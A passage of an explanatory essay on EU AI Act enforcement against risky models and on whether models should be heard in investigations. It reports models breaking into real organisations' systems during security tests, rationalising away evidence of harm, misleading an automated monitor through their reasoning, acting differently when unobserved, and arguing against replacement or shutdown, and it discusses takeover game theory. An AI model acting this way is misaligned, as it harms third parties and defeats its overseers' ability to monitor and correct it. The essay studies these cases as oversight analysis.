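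The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts through an open call, public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI would be relevant even if Apollo were testing another company's model, though the rule does not automatically exclude evaluators with such contracts.

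The company can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The rules on evaluations also do not entitle the company to comment on draft results, whereas Anthropic could comment on drafts of METR's reviews. The company is first guaranteed a chance to dispute the results when the Commission proposes to act on them.

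### Orders and fines

Suppose the tests show that Heron gives serious help to hackers. Article 93 allows the Commission to require new safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments in a structured dialogue beforehand, and the Commission can make these binding and close the case.

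The company's basic rights come from Article 94, which applies Article 18 of the EU's general market surveillance rules, Regulation 2019/1020. Before acting, the Commission must give the company at least 10 working days to be heard. Its decision must state the exact grounds and explain how to appeal and by when. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

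| Step | What the Commission can do | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 52) | Reject the company's arguments, or designate a model itself | Argue its case when it notifies; seek reassessment of a designation after six months |
| Expert alert (90) | Investigate | Nothing yet |
| Information request (91) | Demand documents by a deadline | Learn the legal basis and purpose |
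| Evaluation (92) | Demand access and appoint experts | Learn the reasons; object to an expert |
| Measures (93) | Require safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Reply within at least 10 working days, unless the matter is urgent; learn the exact grounds |
| Fine (101) | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | See the preliminary findings and the file; reply within at least 21 days |

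A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company's reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting supporting evidence.

The company can also see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. In general, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted file, and they cannot pass its contents on to the company. This protects other firms' secrets, but the engineers who built Heron might be best able to spot a mistake in a test. Access does not extend to the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel.

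These detailed rights apply only to fines, although an order to withdraw Heron could cost the company far more. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said that an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt more than a fine. If ordered to withdraw Heron, the company could still ask for the evidence, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right of access to their own file, but it would not have the set procedure that applies to fines.

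The Commission can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens fining proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. The implementing rules do not say when such measures expire. The measures could take effect as abruptly as the American order against Fable 5, but Article 94 should at least ensure that the company receives written reasons and a prompt hearing.

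### Appeals to the EU courts

The company normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision. The court checks whether the Commission followed the law and proper procedure, and it usually gives officials some latitude on complex technical questions. It would not run its own tests on Heron. The Commission's decision stays in force during the appeal unless the court separately orders its suspension.

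Fines get a fuller review because Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, unlimited jurisdiction over them. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the possibility of an increase gives a company with a weak case some reason not to appeal.

### AI systems that present a risk

Now suppose another company builds a program on Heron to screen job applicants, and a national authority suspects the program of discriminating against women. Article 79 requires the authority to evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with any information it considers relevant.

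If the program breaks the rules, the authority must require its maker to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The maker has the same right to a hearing as Heron's developer. If the maker does not comply, the authority must restrict or ban the program in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. The notification must include the maker's arguments.

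The other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If none objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities across the EU must also take appropriate action. If one objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the authority and the maker and to decide within six months of the notification. Its decision applies throughout the EU. The periods are shorter for practices that the Act bans.

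The maker may also have decided that its program is not high-risk, perhaps because it performs only a narrow administrative task. Under Article 80, an authority that doubts this can examine the classification and require the maker to meet the high-risk rules. It can also fine a maker that misclassified its program to avoid those rules. Article 82 lets an authority demand changes even to a high-risk system that complies with the Act, if the system still presents a risk. Most of these disputes are still to come, because the rules for most high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products do not apply until August 2028.

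The 2026 amendments moved supervision of one large group of systems from the national authorities to the AI Office. If Heron's developer also sells a chatbot based on Heron, the AI Office will normally supervise the chatbot. A national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

Under Articles 75c and 75d, the developer would receive preliminary findings and access to the file before any decision that the chatbot breaks the rules, even if no fine followed. The AI Office would also have to publish that decision, which the articles on models do not require. The developer therefore has clearer rights when contesting an order about its chatbot than one about Heron itself.

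### Who else can take part

Article 85 allows any person or organisation to complain to the relevant authority about a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not guarantee an investigation. Help Net Security reports that the AI Office's complaint form requires senders to identify themselves and does not cover model developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Someone who thinks Heron is dangerous could use the form to complain about the chatbot, but not about the developer's failure to test the model properly.

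Businesses that build products on Heron have a stronger position. Under Article 89 they can complain to the Commission about the model's developer if they give reasons and describe the facts. If their complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before it closes the case. They may know Heron's faults well, but they depend on its developer and may not want to offend it.

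Employees and contractors can use a separate whistleblower tool to send information and answer follow-up questions anonymously. OpenAI's staff could use it to report a problem that they could not raise confidentially with Apollo.

If an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under such a rule, Eric Loomis could have asked how his COMPAS score influenced his sentence, though he would not necessarily have been entitled to the formula behind it.

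Consumer organisations can also act outside these procedures. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue companies in national courts on behalf of consumers.

None of these people or groups can make the Commission test a model. The Act does not entitle them to see the developer's documents or to appeal if the Commission decides that a model is acceptable. A researcher with evidence that the Commission has missed a danger would have to persuade the AI Office or the scientific panel to take it up.

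### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August and the title as "Simple request for information", while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a model developer that fails to comply with a request under Article 91, even a "simple" one. By contrast, a company can choose not to answer a simple request about an AI system.

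Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned model security, independent external evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The two outlets may have applied the same number to different requests. Arab48 also pointed out that a request does not prove a breach.

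The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, and some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

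### Delay, inexperience and reliance on the developer's documents

The procedure could easily be too slow. The Commission has no fixed deadline for answering a developer's arguments about classification, finishing an evaluation or deciding on a fine. Developers release new models every few months, so Heron's successor might be on sale before the Commission reached a conclusion about Heron. Unless the Commission orders interim measures, a dangerous model stays on the market in the meantime, which favours its developer. Developers also have longer to meet the Act's requirements for older models, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 for any model released before 2 August 2025.

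It is too early to say how well the procedure works, because requests for information are its first formal stage. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, welcomed the draft implementing rules because they provided "much-needed legal certainty". The final rules make the steps clearer, but they do not settle how much evidence amounts to a serious and substantiated concern, or how urgent a danger must be before the Commission can act without a hearing. The first contested case will probably depend on questions like these.

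The Commission's reliance on the developer's documents is a more serious weakness. The Commission can test a model for compliance only when the information it has gathered is insufficient, and it may not know what is missing. Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure and OpenAI's first set of Hugging Face transcripts were both misleading until outsiders questioned them. Fines for misleading answers discourage lying, but they do less to prevent mistakes and omissions that nobody notices.

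When the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can demand access to a model even if there is no gap in the documents, and that access can be deeper than most outside evaluators have had. It needs enough skilled people to use that access. The Act allows it to bring in outside experts, but many of the best candidates already work with the developers whose models they would be testing.

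## Whether the model itself should be heard

Under the EU's procedure, developers, experts, customers and employees can all take part in judging a suspect model, but the model itself has no part. People have offered two separate reasons for asking it. First, a model that has misbehaved may be able to help explain why. Its answers are therefore evidence, even if it cannot feel anything, and investigators should test them like any other evidence. Second, a model may have interests that a decision could harm. If so, it should be heard partly out of fairness, and somebody owes it a reply.

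### What Anthropic told the models

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information.

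Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" assumed that real systems were part of the exercise. Both companies could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully, and Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. But it criticised Mythos 5 for the lengths it had gone to, and noted that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that its target was real.

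Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its mind about the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) blamed biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The July explanation had suited the company, since a faulty test environment is easier to fix than a faulty model. The revision went against that interest, which makes it more credible.

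By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026. The first search had missed it, and staff discovered the gap while collecting transcripts for METR's inquiry, which had not yet produced any findings.

### Questioning a model about what it did

To question a model, Anthropic's researchers cut off the transcript of an incident partway through, inserted a message from a human and let the model reply. They could return the model to different moments in the incident, which is impossible with a human witness, and ask the same question many times in different words.

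Mythos 5's answers varied widely depending on when and how the researchers asked. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. Later in the run, that figure fell to almost zero, although there were by then more signs that it was on the real internet. When the researchers presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read, it acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers rather than 13.

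When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly concluded this for 1 per cent of them during the incident. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, so something about the long run of earlier work had biased its judgement. Because copies of the same model gave opposite answers depending on what they had just been doing,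 it is also unclear whom an investigator is hearing.

Opus 4.7 was more forthcoming. It answered 89 per cent of the time that its target was a real company, and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to be there. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. But the question also asked what it should do if it could not point to a specific grant of permission, which strongly hinted at the expected answer.

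### Testing an explanation against conduct

A better way to check a model's explanation is to change the fact the explanation depends on and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic did this by editing the transcripts and replaying them.

| Model and its explanation | What the researchers added | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: it had permission | A notice that access was not permitted | Contact with the real system fell from about 69 to 23 per cent of replays |
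| Opus 4.7: it had permission | A firm prohibition from the operator | Contact stopped completely |
| Mythos 5: its surroundings were simulated | Signs that they were real | No clear change, even when it acknowledged the signs |
| Mythos 5: its surroundings were simulated | A plain statement that a connection led to the live internet | It abandoned its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |

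Opus 4.7's account of itself was broadly right. Permission did affect its behavior, but it had never checked whether it had permission. Mythos 5's account was at best incomplete, because growing evidence against its explanation changed its writing more than its actions.

Replays also undermined a finding from July, that the internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign about newer models. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. In 225 of 300 answers, it said that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with its task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

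The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap in a separate incident during its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the Institute often got the model to acknowledge that going ahead would cause harm, but the model went ahead anyway. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Asking the models would hardly settle this, since a model that recognises a test may not mention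 it.

A model can also be wrong about itself without any motive to mislead. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. It estimated the total roughly and calculated the last digit separately, then combined the two. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, an explanation it had presumably learned from human writing. In later experiments, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted an idea in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the idea about a fifth of the time. Models therefore seem to have some ability to observe themselves, but too little for an investigator to rely on.

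### What METR is asking

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, two days before Anthropic's disclosure. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would ask about the agent's conduct, as in the later investigation at OpenAI, including whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also ask what caused the behaviour, such as whether particular training runs had rewarded it, and whether the developer's remedies would address those causes.

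A model's own account is useful mainly as evidence of what it did, because a model is a poor source on its own training. METR therefore wants investigators to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

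Anthropic signed an agreement that lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it. In July, Anthropic had also said that METR's review would include access to the models involved, so METR should be able to put its own questions to them. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not question the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

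METR does not appear to have published findings yet. In late November, its website's list of updates had no report on the Claude incidents, though the list also omits METR's August investigation at OpenAI. METR's November report on Anthropic's research was a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* points out. METR could add most by investigating the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, because Anthropic could not find a single origin for it. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of that run.

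### What developers do about a model's possible interests

Nobody knows whether today's models have experiences, or interests that matter morally. Anthropic treats the question as open and takes some precautions. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their development and use before retiring them, and to record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

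Claude Sonnet 3.6 was the first model Anthropic interviewed about its retirement. It was broadly neutral but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic wrote a standard protocol and published guidance for those users. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic gave it a newsletter and kept the model available to paying customers.

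Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, covers disagreement more generally. Anthropic commits to seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it and to developing ways for Claude to object. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, like a conscientious objector, but it must not use deception or sabotage to resist being paused or retrained.

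Anthropic has also included welfare assessments in its system cards since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The nonprofit Eleos AI Research interviewed that model before release and warned against taking its statements about its own experience at face value, because they depended heavily on how the interviewer framed the questions. Anthropic's own tests, which relied partly on behaviour, found that the model tended to avoid harmful tasks and showed apparent distress when users persisted with abusive requests. In August 2025 the company let Opus 4 and 4.1 end such conversations as a last resort. Behaviour is a better basis for action than an interview, because a model's choices between alternatives are harder to attribute to the wording of a question.

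Other companies have been less willing. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that work on model welfare was premature and dangerous because it would encourage people to believe that chatbots are conscious. He wanted developers to avoid building systems that seem conscious. OpenAI's published rules have required its models neither to confidently claim nor to confidently deny that they are conscious. That is a sensible answer to give the public, but a model trained to give it cannot provide independent evidence of whether it is conscious.

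### Arguments against a hearing

A developer that interviews its own model is questioning something it has trained to answer in certain ways. Sonnet 3.6's neutral attitude to retirement might reflect real indifference, or just the even-tempered manner its training rewarded. Mythos 5 answered "private" questions differently, which suggests that a model's statements depend on who it thinks is listening. Interviewers could test how stable the answers are by varying the wording and letting outsiders ask some of the questions, but training can also produce stable answers.

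A deceptive model might use a hearing to avoid an adverse finding, but a model can also mislead its judges without intending to. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to conclude that nobody was at risk. Whoever judges a model should therefore assess its actions before reading its explanation.

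Critics also fear that giving models standing would make them harder to switch off. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told *The Guardian* in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would be a huge mistake, because people might not be allowed to shut down systems that already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments.

It would also be odd to give the model an advocate before giving one to the people it might harm.

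### Arguments for a hearing

The best evidence for hearing the model comes from the fourth Claude incident. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to end it. The command to end the task failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into somebody else's systems. A working command, or a person who noticed the first attempt, might have prevented the break-in.

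The internal research model behaved similarly. In replays where the instructions allowed it to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. Anthropic could justify offering this exit purely as a safety measure, without deciding whether the model minds anything.

A model with a legitimate way to object may also have less reason to use an illegitimate one. Anthropic gave this as one reason for its 2025 commitments. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 generally preferred to argue against being replaced, but resorted to worse behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. The tests were artificial, and nobody has shown that an interview at retirement makes a model behave better beforehand, but an interview requires few resources.

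Hearing a model does not require giving it a veto. Courts and agencies often hear people and then decide against them, as they did with Eldridge and Loomis. A developer can likewise record a model's objection, answer it and still retire the model on the planned date.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go much further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They imagine humans and a powerful AI system with conflicting goals. Humans can leave the system running or try to shut it down, and the system can leave humans alone or try to take control. If neither side can trust the other, each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, where both end up worse off than if neither had attacked.

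Salib and Goldstein propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems could then profit from a long series of small trades, and an attack would end those profits. The argument does not depend on whether the system is conscious. Salib and Goldstein think a bare right not to be switched off would do much less for safety, because it gives humans no benefit and gives the AI system little reason to believe that humans will respect it.

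The scheme works only while each side expects to gain more from trade than from attacking. A system that could do everything humans do, and was confident of winning, would lose little by attacking. The argument also gives little reason to grant rights to present models, because they cannot credibly threaten an attack.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a different objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), warning that people could use AI systems with legal personality to escape their own liability. A family like the Raines might then have to sue a chatbot with no money instead of the company that built it. Legislators have begun to rule out legal personality for AI, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person.

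### From a recorded statement to a power to delay

Appointing a human advocate for the model would go further than interviewing it but stop short of giving it legal rights. Courts already appoint guardians for people who cannot speak for themselves. Christopher Stone proposed the same for forests and rivers in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality and human representatives in 2017. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, recommends a more modest version, in which each AI company would make one person responsible for the welfare of its models.

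| Step | What happens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded statement | Someone questions the model and keeps the answers | The answers may be useful, now or later |
| Written reply | The developer has to respond to the model's objections | The model may have noticed something that people missed |
| Human advocate | A person with access to the evidence argues for the model's interests | The model may have interests, and a person can work out what they are |
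| Power to delay | An objection can postpone a decision | Those interests may outweigh the risk of waiting |

There is already a good case for recorded statements and written replies, because both take little effort and could improve an investigation even if models have no interests. An advocate is harder to justify, because it would have to rely on the model's self-reports and on behavioural tests of uncertain meaning, whereas a river's guardian can measure pollution. An advocate appointed and paid by the developer would also have the same weakness as an auditor chosen by the developer.

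A power to delay a shutdown would be a mistake at present, because it would keep a possibly dangerous model running to protect interests that may not exist. Such a power is also largely unnecessary if the developer preserves the weights, since it can switch the model back on. The developer can therefore shut the model down at once and hear objections afterwards, much as the agency in Eldridge's case could stop his payments first because it could repay him later. A later hearing could not undo the deletion of a model's only copy, so that decision has the strongest case for waiting until objections are heard, and the wait would cost little more than storage.
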